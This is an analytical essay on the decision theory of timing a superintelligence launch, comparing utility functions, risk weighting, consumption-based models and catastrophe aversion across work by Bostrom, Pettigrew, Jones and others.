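Like the power function, the logarithm lets a long enough life justify a very high risk of death, though the life must be far longer. With k at 8 years, a 90 percent risk of death is worth taking only for a life of about 480 million years or more. Exponential utility and x/(x + k) avoid this problem because they have a ceiling. But someone who already expects a long life is close to that ceiling, so no further gain can matter much to her.

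Some parameter choices imply attitudes to risk that are not easy to defend. With a κ of 0.02, a person who is certain to live another 400 years would refuse an attempt to gain a billion years if it carried more than a 1 in 3,000 risk of immediate death. If she had 1,400 years left, she would refuse at any risk above 1 in 1.4 trillion, which is lower than the risk of dying on a short walk. With a power function and a γ of 0.26, the same person would give up her 1,400 years for a chance at a billion even if the risk of death were as high as 99.995 percent.

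Beckstead and Thomas call the first attitude timidity, and it applies to the quality of life as well as its length. For someone with 40 years left and a κ of 0.02, making each of the 1,400 years after a launch ten times as good changes the break-even risk by less than a billionth of a percentage point.

The function x/(x + k) approaches its ceiling more slowly. If k is 20 years, a person with 1,400 years left would still accept a risk of death of up to 1.4 percent for an endless life. This is a more believable compromise, although the maximum risk for someone with 40 years left, 33 percent, depends entirely on k. Experiments with ordinary lifespans can estimate k only by assuming that the curve has this shape.

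### The problem at zero

A power function with a γ of 1 or more gives immediate death a utility of minus infinity, so it rules out any risk of immediate death, including the risk from launching now or crossing the road. Bostrom's timing model would still permit a launch slightly later, because people would have lived a little first and failure would no longer have infinite disutility. At a γ of exactly 1, where the power function becomes the logarithm of x, someone should wait about three months if the risk is 1 percent and 21.5 years if it is 50 percent, even if nobody is doing safety research and the launch gets no safer.

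When γ is below 1, immediate death has a utility of zero and no longer carries an infinite penalty, but the slope of the utility curve at zero is still infinite. At a γ of 0.26, the first day of a person's remaining life is worth 4.6 times as much as an average day in the first year of that remaining life, which is why the model can recommend a wait that does little for safety.

Bostrom's published table contains a mistake that hides this effect. For a 50 percent risk with no safety progress, it says to launch as soon as possible. His formula gives immediate launch an expected utility of 14.85, half of the utility of 65.1 discounted QALYs. Waiting 1.7 years gives 15.11:

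½ · u(1.6) + ½ · u(60.9) = 15.11.

Waiting is therefore better, by as much as seven months of healthy life. In the next row of the table, where the risk falls by 0.1 percent a year, the recommended wait is 1.9 years. Stopping such slow research shouldn't cut the wait from 1.9 years to nothing. The row without progress probably compares launching now only with never launching, which was enough for the linear model but isn't here.

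The wait depends heavily on γ. With no safety progress and a 50 percent risk, it rises from 1.7 years at a γ of 0.26 to 4.1 years at 0.35 and 8.9 years at 0.5. With a 20 percent risk, it is only three days at 0.26. Extra time has the same value in the model whether or not people know what is coming, so a wish for time to say goodbye or finish something important does not explain these waits. Besides, 1.7 years is more than anyone needs to say goodbye.

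Exponential utility, x/(x + k) and log(1 + x/k) all have a finite slope at zero, so they have much less of this problem. In Bostrom's table for exponential utility, immediate launch is best at a 50 percent risk, whether research lowers that risk by 0.1 percent or 1 percent a year. Under the power function, it is best to wait 1.9 years in the first case and 4.4 years in the second.

### Counting the years already lived

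Bostrom's model counts years from the present, so a 30-year-old who dies today gets zero, as if she had never lived. We could instead apply the utility function to her whole life, so that dying today leaves her with 30 years and a successful launch gives her 1,430.

If γ stays at 0.26, counting the years she has already lived makes her less cautious. Her break-even risk for a life of 1,400 more years rises from 92.8 to 94.7 percent, because she no longer stands to lose everything. In the main model, adding 30 years to both outcomes shortens the best wait at a 50 percent risk from 8.4 years to about 7.5, though this estimate is crude because the future years are discounted and the past ones are not. Counting past years also removes the waits that have nothing to do with safety. With a 50 percent risk and no research, counting just the most recent 21 months of her life makes immediate launch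 the best choice.

But the γ of 0.26 came from people's answers about their remaining years, so if we move the zero, we have to estimate γ again. Suppose the median cancer patient was 30 years old and thinking about his whole life. He was then comparing a total of 34 years for certain with an even chance of 30 or 40, and he would need a γ of about 2.8 to be indifferent.

At that value, he would accept a 9.1 percent risk to have 60 years left instead of 40, and a risk of about 21 percent for either 1,400 years or an endless life. Changing the starting point of the count reduces the acceptable risk from 93 percent to 21 percent without changing his answer.

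The two functions in between also come from counting past years. With a γ of 1, counting k past years gives log(x + k), which ranks gambles as log(1 + x/k) does. With a γ of 2, it gives −1/(x + k), which ranks them as x/(x + k) does. For a 30-year-old who counts her whole life, k is 30, and her break-even risk for 1,400 more years is 78 percent at a γ of 1 and 42 percent at a γ of 2. In the main timing model, with a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, these functions recommend waits of 9.6 and 12.2 years.

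When past years count toward utility, γ can exceed 1 without forbidding every risk, though any γ above 1 puts a ceiling on acceptable risk. The difficulty is that this ceiling rises with age, even among people with the same number of years left, simply because older people have already lived longer. At a γ of 2.8, a 30-year-old with 40 years left should never accept more than a 21 percent risk, but a 70-year-old with 40 years left should accept up to 44 percent.

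Bostrom has a reason to reject this, since he thinks a healthy year does not lose value merely because someone has already lived seventy. If he is right, only the years ahead should count, but then the count has to start again every year.

### Why restarting the count changes the plan

Under the power function, people who rerun the model postpone the launch again, because the years they have just lived no longer count. Without safety progress, a person facing a 50 percent risk plans to wait 1.7 years. When she then reruns the model, the risk and her prospects are unchanged, so it recommends another 1.7 years. She could keep postponing the launch until she died, even though her first calculation ranked launching after 1.7 years far above never launching. At a 20 percent risk, she would postpone it every three days. Even with research, the formula never strictly recommends launching at once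 while any risk remains.

Exponential utility is unaffected by dropping the past. Since

1 − e^(−κ(a + x)) = (1 − e^(−κa)) + e^(−κa) · (1 − e^(−κx)),

adding a years to every outcome changes the scale of her utilities but not the order of her choices. If we apply the function to individual lives without discounting, a person with a κ of 0.004 always launches at a risk of 18.1 percent, however often she reconsiders.

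Bostrom's version still has a different inconsistency. A plan made today measures later years in today's discounted QALYs, which shrink by about 5.5 percent a year because of discounting and deaths. When people rerun the model later, they measure the QALYs still to be gained from that new starting point, so the gain looks larger. Exponential utility makes people more averse to large gambles than to small ones, so they become more cautious. Someone who had waited the recommended 7.4 years would wait about four months more. A power function is unaffected by this change of scale, but is inconsistent because it leaves out the past. Linear utility avoids both problems.

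Counting the years already lived would prevent the delays under the power function. If the count starts at birth, however, old people's future years have less value from the outset. Starting at the date of the first plan avoids this but makes choices depend on an arbitrary date. Two people of the same age and health would then choose differently in 2040 because one had made a first plan in 2026 and the other had not.

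### Giving less weight to good chances

Under all these functions, people are cautious because later years are worth less to them. The philosopher Lara Buchak offered another explanation in 2013. In her theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a person may value every year equally and still refuse a fair gamble because she gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She is sure to see 49 at one nature reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The average at the second reserve is 50, so expected utility theory implies that she should go there. Pettigrew thinks it rational for her to prefer the certain 49.

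Buchak's theory starts with the utility of the worst outcome and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function R of the probability of getting at least that much. R rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. For a launch with two outcomes, this gives

x_fail + R(1 − p) · (x_success − x_fail).

If R(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If R(x) = x^k with k above 1, the person is risk-averse. At k = 2, for example, an even chance of success gets a weight of 1/4. Sheila will choose the 49 species if her k is above about 1.03.

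In the choice between launching now and never, with every year counted equally, the break-even condition is (1 − p)^k · L1 = L0, so

p* = 1 − (L0/L1)^(1/k).

This is the power-utility formula with 1/k in place of α, so squaring the chance of success has the same effect as taking the square root of the years. Both give a break-even risk of 18.4 percent for 60 years and 83.1 percent for 1,400, and the risk approaches 100 percent as the lifespan grows without limit. Risk weights of this form therefore don't remove the problem of very long lives. A k of 1.35 corresponds to Bostrom's γ of 0.26, and the cancer patient's answer gives a k of 1.32.

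We can't tell from a single gamble which explanation is right. The trade-off experiments of Bleichrodt and Pinto are more informative because they cancel out probability weights, and most of the students still gave later years less value. That is evidence that risk weights don't fully explain people's choices, but people could have both attitudes. With α = 0.74 and k = 1.5, the exponent in the break-even formula is 0.74/1.5, and the acceptable risk for 1,400 years is 82.7 percent. We would need to measure k separately to combine them like this, because an estimate of γ from simple gambles already includes any probability weighting.

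### Where squared chances and square roots part ways

Square-root utility and squared chances give different launch dates once people can wait. Under Bostrom's main assumptions, with a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the recommended wait is 10.0 years with square-root utility and 12.1 years with squared chances. The risk at launch is then 17.5 percent and 14.0 percent, respectively.

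The shrinking of the prize doesn't explain this difference. If we ignore the years people live before the launch, success is worth (1 − p) · √C under one rule and (1 − p)² · C under the other, where C is the prize at the launch date. The second expression is the square of the first, so both are largest for a launch at 8.4 years.

The two rules give different answers when we include the years before the launch. With risk weights, each of those years counts in full because a person gets it whether the launch succeeds or fails, while the prize counts for less because it depends on success. With square-root utility, each of those years adds a lot if the launch fails, but success is likely by then, and in that case the year adds little to a long life. Without discounting or a gain in quality, the prize is so large that the years before the launch hardly matter, and the rules recommend waits of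 14.4 and 15.0 years.

Here too, the order of averaging matters. The calculation above squares the chance that a launch succeeds but averages ordinary deaths during the wait into life expectancy. A person who dies in the third year of waiting has also had a bad outcome, and someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight should include it. Her chance of living to see a successful launch is

e^(−m0t) · (1 − p),

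and squaring this increases the weight of both dangers.

If we apply the risk weights to each person's whole range of possible lifespans, the best wait in the main model falls from 12.1 to 8.4 years. Without discounting or a gain in quality, it falls from 15.0 to 9.4 years, only about three weeks longer than the best wait for someone who isn't risk-averse. Risk weights therefore give people little personal reason to wait longer when they face a steady chance of dying even without a catastrophe.

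Risk weights can also make plans inconsistent, even for someone with linear utility, to whom years already lived don't matter. Suppose a person who squares her chances is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, she gets 100 years. If it lands tails, she must choose between 48 years for certain and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of 70 years and a 20 percent chance of death. Before the flip, she prefers to plan on taking the gamble after tails, because that plan has a risk-weighted value of 64.2 years and the safe plan has 61. But if the coin lands tails, the gamble is worth only 0.8² · 70 = 44.8 years to her, so she takes the 48. A policy that depends on the results of safety tests could have the same problem, because the people who made it might not want to follow it once they had the results.

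### Choosing for people who are more cautious

A launch affects people who have different attitudes to risk. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together, whose leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five would go on and three would turn back, although all eight agree about the odds and how bad an injury would be. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. Buchak goes further and holds that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

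Pettigrew finds this too strong, because one very cautious person in a million could then decide the matter. He would give cautious people extra weight without letting them overrule everyone else, and suggests a weighted average of people's R functions as one way to do this.

That method affects Bostrom's choice less than one might expect. Suppose half the population is neutral about risk, the other half squares its chances, and the cautious half gets three times as much weight. The group's function is then R(x) = ¼x + ¾x². The break-even risk for 1,400 years is 91 percent, compared with 97 percent for the neutral half and 83 percent for the cautious half. When the chance of success is small, its square is much smaller, so the neutral half contributes most of the average despite its lower weight. A planner who wanted to protect the cautious would have to average the risks that people accept,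 or give the most cautious group a veto.

### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew uses risk weights to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future. He values four possible futures in years of extremely happy human life. In the best, ten billion people flourish for a billion years, for a total of 10^19. In the worst, the same number of people suffer for just as long, for a total of −10^19. A mediocre future is worth 10^11, and extinction within a century is worth 10^4.

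He gives the happy future a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million, which makes the happy future a hundred times as likely. Extinction has a probability of 1 percent, and the mediocre future is by far the most likely. A donor can give to a charity that makes extinction slightly less likely or to one that works for a painless end to humanity. The donation lowers or raises the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, depending on the charity, and the other three futures keep their relative odds.

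Under expected utility, preventing extinction is clearly better and adds the equivalent of about a billion very happy years. With R(x) = x^1.5, hastening extinction is better because the weights change. The happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the miserable future's rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million, nearly five times that of the happy one. With these numbers, the ranking changes when the exponent k is about 1.41, not much above the 1.32 that would explain the cancer patient's answer.

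Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any probability of extinction, but it is more sensitive to other assumptions. At a k of 1.5, preventing extinction becomes the better choice again if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. The same happens if the donations also modestly improve the odds of a good future when humanity survives. He doesn't claim that anyone should work for extinction, and expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's view of value or with consequentialism. One could equally conclude that a theory is a poor guide to choices like this one if it discounts small chances of enormous good much more heavily than small chances of enormous harm.

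The argument can't arise in Bostrom's model, where the worst outcome is zero further years. Suppose we add an outcome worse than death: a 5 percent chance that a launch leaves people in misery as bad as 1,400 good years are good. For someone with 40 years left and linear utility, the acceptable risk of death falls from 97 to 87 percent. If she squares her chances, it falls from 83 to 59 percent. The power function can't be used here, because it isn't defined for negative totals.

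## When the diminishing returns are in consumption

In Bostrom's main model, the diminishing returns are in years of life. Economists who study growth usually place them in yearly consumption instead, so a second car adds less utility than the first, but a second year of life adds as much as the first, apart from discounting. Diminishing returns in consumption make greater wealth a poor reason to risk extinction, but they barely weaken the case for taking the same risk for a longer life.

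### Why richer people buy survival

Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), multiply the number of years a person can expect by the utility of each year, u(c), where c is yearly consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

The constant ū matters here because death has a utility of zero, so ū determines how much better living is than dying. In most of economics, adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing. Including ū also allows γ to exceed 1 without making death infinitely bad, because the model treats death as a separate outcome, not as zero consumption. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so no amount of wealth can raise the utility of a year above ū.

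The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c).

American regulators value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 per remaining year. Consumption is about $40,000 per person a year, so v is roughly 6. If we set today's consumption to 1, γ = 2 implies ū = 7 and v(c) = 7c − 1. Doubling consumption then raises v from 6 to 13, compared with a rise to only 6.7 under logarithmic utility (γ = 1).

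As people grow richer, they should therefore spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. Hall and Jones used this to explain why health care rose from 5.2 percent of American spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. They took a γ of 2 from research on saving, asset prices and labour supply, and most of their projections put the best share for health care above 30 percent by 2050. Studies support their explanation, finding that the value people place on survival grows about twice as fast as income. But richer Americans do not spend proportionally more on health than poorer ones. Hall and Jones think this may be because insurance limits people's choices.

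### How long to run a dangerous technology

Charles Jones, one of the two economists behind that model, applied it to artificial intelligence in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). A planner can run an AI system that makes consumption grow at a yearly rate a but carries a yearly extinction risk d. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(aT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−dT). The planner chooses T to maximise

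e^(−dT) · u(c0 · e^(aT)).

In this simplified model, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and consumption stays constant afterwards. The population and the discount rate scale every option equally, so they cancel out.

Another year of use raises consumption by a fraction a and puts everyone's life at risk with probability d. The planner should therefore continue until

v(c) = a/d.

Jones set growth at 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate. He tried extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent a year, which he says are made up. At 1 percent, the ratio of growth to risk, a/d, is 10, so the planner runs the system until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. The row for γ = 1.5 applies his formula to a value between the ones he used.

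| γ over consumption | Growth in consumption | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40.0 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25-fold | 8.1 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2.4% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer, about the gap between the United States and the poorest countries today. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years.

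If the yearly risk is 2 percent, a/d is 5. A year of life is already worth six times consumption, so the planner does not switch the system on at any γ in the table. The logarithmic result is also sensitive to the starting value of life. If a year were worth four times consumption instead of six, the planner would run the system for 60 years and accept a total risk of 45 percent.

People with different incomes would also disagree. Suppose γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2 percent. Someone with half the average American consumption has a v of 2.5 and would want to run the system for 5.4 years, at a total risk of about 10 percent. Someone with twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse to run it even at a yearly risk of 1 percent.

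### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching. The extinction risk comes once, at the start, and success either permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year or immediately makes consumption infinite. It may also cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the break-even risk at a discount rate of 1 percent, net of births.

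| γ over consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a γ of 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, an implication Jones finds unappealing. At a γ of 2, it justifies a risk of only 7 percent, because it raises the utility of a year only from 6 to 7 and ordinary growth would have brought people part of the way there. In an interview with Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones said that growth of 10 percent a year would be "just as good as a singularity". That is nearly true at a γ of 2 or 3, but far from true at 1.01.

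Longer life raises the break-even risk much more than faster growth does. If the AI system halved the death rate and left growth at 2 percent, the break-even risk at a γ of 2 would be 26 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for faster growth alone. With discounting, halving the death rate raises the value of a constant stream of utility from 50 years' worth to 66.7. The old total is three-quarters of the new one, so the break-even risk is roughly a quarter. The value of γ hardly matters because each additional year brings a full year's utility, however rich people already are.

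The benefit Bostrom considers is mainly longer life, so the break-even risk is high in this model too. With his death rates, his 3 percent discount rate and a γ of 2, it is 48 percent if growth rises from 2 to 10 percent. In his own linear model, it is 44 percent if quality of life stays the same.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the break-even risk, depending on whether the death rate also falls. Jones lowered the net discount rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which gives later generations far more weight. At a γ of 2, this cut the break-even risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would now destroy more value. When the death rate was also halved, the same change in the discount rate raised the break-even risk from 30 to 91 percent.

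Much of that 91 percent comes from additional people. The model holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones argues that this faster growth is not essential, and gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. The acceptable risk in that example is still high, at 50 percent, but far below 91 percent.

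### Whether wealth has a ceiling

The caution in these results depends on ū staying fixed. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post by Tom Houlden on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell. New medicines, foods and devices may let a very rich person live better today than a person of unlimited wealth could have lived a thousand years ago. If so, the ceiling ū rises with technology. If AI doubled it from 7 to 14, the break-even risk for 10 percent growth without longer life would rise from 4.9 to 53 percent at a γ of 2.

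Bostrom assumes that life becomes twice as good after a launch. With logarithmic utility, consumption would have to rise about 400-fold to double the utility of a year. At a γ of 2, even infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth. If we replace his doubling with that sixth in the linear timing model, the best wait, starting from a 50 percent risk, rises from 6.7 to 9.8 years. Someone who accepts a γ of 2 can still expect life to become twice as good, but the improvement has to come from better health or new kinds of experience, not from more of what money already buys.

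The function also gives implausible results at low incomes. With a γ of 2 and a ū of 7, the utility of a year falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700. Billions of people live on less, and the model implies that they would be better off dead. With a γ of 3, the threshold rises to about $11,000. A function fitted to Americans is therefore a poor guide to a decision that affects everyone.

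The LessWrong post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) defends Jones' ceiling on the utility of consumption but objects that he sets no similar ceiling for population. Jones adds up everyone's utility, so fast enough population growth after a success could justify almost any risk, and a society that kept taking such risks would eventually destroy itself. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent and makes consumption infinite, the acceptable risk is 52 percent when welfare is proportional to population, 36 percent when it depends on the logarithm of population, and 8 percent under a more sharply curved function.

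The objection is reasonable, but the 36 percent depends on an arbitrary choice of units. harsimony counts the present population as 1, arguing that shifting a utility function makes no difference. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the present population gets the same value as extinction. If we counted individual people, the logarithm would start at about 23, and faster population growth would justify hardly any risk.

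### Pausing before use

Jones mentions that it may be best to delay using AI until safety research has lowered the risk, but he doesn't model the delay. Houlden does, after letting consumption grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI system is off. This change alone makes the planner more cautious. With 10 percent growth when the system is on, a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent and a γ of 1.01, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. At a γ of 2, the planner never uses the system if the discount rate is below 7 percent, since ordinary growth will bring most of the same benefit without the danger.

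To model the pause, Houlden assumes that AI brings growth of 30 percent a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent. In one version, a six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. He reports that the pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. In another version, the risk falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of pause, and he originally found that no pause was worthwhile at higher values of γ.

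In August 2025 he added a correction saying that the code for the second version had stopped at a local optimum. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the table omits. Under the stated assumptions, pausing is worthwhile at a γ of 2. If risk falls by about a tenth each year, the best pause is about 14 years at a discount rate of 2 percent and about five years at 4 percent. Even a six-month pause that lowers the risk to 0.9 percent slightly raises welfare at either discount rate, so the results for the shorter pause may also contain an error.

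A pause is attractive at a γ of 2 because the planner gives up little by waiting. At a 2 percent discount rate, using the AI system immediately raises expected welfare by only about 1 percent, while extinction would destroy everything. Curvature over life years favours waiting for a similar reason. But if AI also extended life, people would lose years of life at their full value during a pause, and curvature over consumption would not reduce that loss.

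### Paying for safety

Spending on safety, like waiting, can lower the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much consumption people should give up to make it safer. He begins by valuing a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year of American GDP per person.

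Let s be the share of income that goes to safety. At the optimal level of spending, s/(1 − s) equals the product of the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, the risk itself, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Jones uses cautious values of 0.01, 1 percent and 180, whose product is 1.8 percent.

His full model has a one-time risk of 1 percent after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even if future generations are given no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the figure falls to 8.3 percent. Across simulations with a wide range of assumptions, the average is above 8 percent, although some combinations of low risk and ineffective research justify spending nothing.

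He again sets γ at 2, but here it has little influence. With the value of life held at 180 years of consumption, the best share to spend on safety is 20.8 percent under linear utility, about 18 percent when γ is 1 and 14 percent when γ is 3. More curvature lowers this share because each further cut in consumption hurts more. In his earlier paper, curvature made people cautious by reducing the benefit of becoming much richer. In this one, AI arrives whatever people spend, and the value of the lives at risk comes directly from regulators' figures.

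*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models how a society's willingness to pay for safety changes over centuries. In the model, better technology raises both the consumption a society can afford and the yearly risk of extinction, but the society can lower the risk by giving up some consumption. At first, people are poor and spend nothing on safety, so the risk rises. As they grow richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they eventually spend enough to make the risk fall.

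Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. When the society spends the best amount on safety, the benefit of consuming 1 percent more equals the harm from the extra risk. The benefit is proportional to c^(1−γ), and the harm is proportional to the yearly risk multiplied by the value of the future. If γ is above 1, the value of the future approaches a ceiling, so the risk must keep falling as consumption grows. At a γ of 1.5, it eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe, and if γ is below 1, it settles at a constant level above zero.

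With a γ of 1.5, growth of 2 percent and a current catastrophe risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise it by 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would spend less time at dangerous levels of technology. The diminishing returns to consumption that make Jones's planner refuse to gamble for wealth are therefore also a reason to grow faster.

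This argument for speed applies to dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as nuclear arsenals. It does not easily apply to the launch of superintelligence, where the danger comes from introducing the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner place Jones's AI model in this second category and find that faster development then does not generally make people safer. If each new technology carries the same risk whenever it arrives, introducing it sooner does not change that risk. In Bostrom's model, the risk falls while people wait, so launching superintelligence sooner is more dangerous.

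### Why 2 and 0.26 are not rival estimates

A γ of 2 over consumption and Bostrom's γ of 0.26 over life years describe different gambles, so the first is not a more cautious estimate of the second. With a γ of 2, a person facing an even chance of doubling or halving her consumption would accept a guaranteed cut of 20 percent instead. With a γ of 0.26, a person facing an even chance of 20 or 80 years of life would accept a guaranteed 47.4 years, only slightly below the average of 50. Someone could make both choices, and we can infer little about one from the other.

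Swapping the two values of γ produces absurd advice. If γ over consumption were 0.26, Jones's first planner would never switch the AI system off as long as the yearly extinction risk was below 7.4 percent, because the utility of consumption would always grow faster than the chance of survival shrank, and extinction would then be certain. If γ over remaining life years were 2, nobody should accept any risk of immediate death, even for a cure.

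One model can include both kinds of curvature. Hall and Jones mention a version in which lifetime utility is x^α · u(c), where x is life expectancy. The table applies this form to someone with 40 years left, with a γ of 2 over consumption throughout and no discounting or ordinary growth. The last column sets α at 0.74, which corresponds to Bostrom's 0.26.

| Result of a successful launch | Break-even risk, all years equal | Break-even risk, α = 0.74 |
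|---|---|---|
| Infinite consumption, 40 years | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Today's consumption, 80 years | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| Infinite consumption, 80 years | 57.1% | 48.7% |
| Today's consumption, 1,400 years | 97.1% | 92.8% |
| Infinite consumption, 1,400 years | 97.6% | 93.8% |

Adding infinite wealth to 1,400 years of life raises the risk worth taking by one percentage point. The second row also shows how much risk is acceptable under Jones's approach when the gain is longer life. Without discounting, a person who would give up a fifth of her income to avoid a gamble with her consumption is indifferent between taking and refusing a coin flip that would either double her remaining life or kill her immediately. No value of γ, which applies only to consumption, can explain why someone would refuse that flip.

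## Many separate deaths compared with the death of everyone

The curvature discussed so far describes how one person values her own life or consumption. Launching superintelligence would risk killing everyone at once, which many people think is much worse than the same number of deaths at different times. No individual utility function can express that difference, however concave it is. Accounting for it requires deciding how to combine the fates of different people.

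### Two people, one coin or two

Suppose Ann and Bob each have a 50 percent chance of dying today and will otherwise live for L more years. If one coin toss decides for both, they live or die together. If each has a separate coin, there is a 25 percent chance that both die and a 50 percent chance that only one does. A single coin could also decide which of them dies, so that exactly one of them dies.

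In all three cases each person's expected utility is ½ · u(L) + ½ · u(0), so their sum is u(L) + u(0). A more concave u makes a 50 percent risk of death look worse, but it can't make a shared risk look worse than separate ones. To tell the cases apart, we have to combine Ann's and Bob's welfare within each outcome before averaging over outcomes.

The table does this in two ways, counting a long life as 1 and immediate death as 0.

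| | Both live | One lives | Neither lives | Sum of expected utilities | Square root of total welfare | Equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin for both | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Separate coins | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1 | 0.85 | 0.375 |
| One certain death | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The square root of total welfare is highest when exactly one person is certain to die. The first survivor adds 1 to it and the second adds only 0.41, so losing both people is more than twice as bad as losing one.

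The last column ranks the cases in the opposite order. The equally distributed equivalent is the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. Here it is the square of the average square root of welfare. If one person lives and the other dies, it is ¼, which is less than the average welfare of ½ because the outcome is unequal.

### The case for avoiding catastrophe

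Bostrom's timing model already contains a form of catastrophe aversion, because it averages deaths during the wait into life expectancy but doesn't do the same for deaths at launch. We would need an argument about society to justify treating the two kinds of death differently.

*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) gives a strong reason to doubt that there is one. If everyone will share the same fate, the population is like one person taking a risk, and society should respect what all its members prefer. Catastrophe aversion can violate this principle. Suppose that everyone has 40 years left, values every year equally and would accept a 95 percent risk of death for a 5 percent chance of 1,400 years of life. A planner who applied a γ of 0.26 to the average life would accept a risk of at most 92.8 percent, so they would refuse a gamble that everyone wanted.

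Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophe avoidance appeals to us because a catastrophe in one generation could prevent later generations from existing. His framework already counts every relevant person, including future people if they matter, so this danger provides no further reason for caution. Bostrom's model leaves future people out. Someone who objects to this omission should add them to the calculation. Applying a concave function to the total welfare of the living is a poor substitute, because it would add the same caution even if humanity had no future beyond the people now alive.

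Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) showed that if a utility function over the number of deaths favours a more equal balance of individual risks, it must also be risk-seeking about the number of deaths. If two people face independent risks p1 and p2, the chance that both die is p1 · p2. For a fixed expected number of deaths, this product is largest when the risks are equal. Balancing the risks therefore raises the chance of two deaths and raises the chance of zero deaths by the same amount. Someone who prefers the balanced risks must then prefer a wider spread in the number of deaths.

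In a town of 1,000 people, one certain death and an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of death for each person both mean one expected death. The independent risks carry a 37 percent chance that nobody dies and a 26 percent chance that two or more people die. Keeney's equity condition favours the independent risks, while catastrophe aversion favours the single certain death. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) put this kind of choice to members of the public, and a majority were averse to catastrophe. Later studies have found more evidence against such aversion than for it.

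A function that depends only on the number of deaths gives the same value whether a victim is chosen in advance or by lot. Many people would object that choosing in advance is unfair, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, therefore separated equity in the risks people face from equity in who dies. There are other ideas of equity, and Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined six of them for a society of two people and worked out which were compatible.

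Keeney's conflict also arises from independent risks. In a launch that kills either everyone or nobody, people's risks and outcomes are already equal, so someone who cares about equality has no objection to that feature of a catastrophe.

### How catastrophe aversion discounts the future

Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, considered the possibility that a society's dread of early extinction could justify discounting without any bias against people born later. One might instead expect such a society to give great weight to distant generations.

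Suppose the present generation is certain to exist, the next has a 50 percent chance of existing, and each would have a welfare of 1. If society adds up welfare, a small benefit to the next generation is worth half as much as the same benefit to the present one, because the next generation may never exist. If society instead values each possible history at the square root of its total welfare, the benefit is worth 0.41 times as much. The next generation exists only in the longer history, where total welfare is already higher and each addition counts for less, while a benefit to the present generation also helps in the history that ends early.

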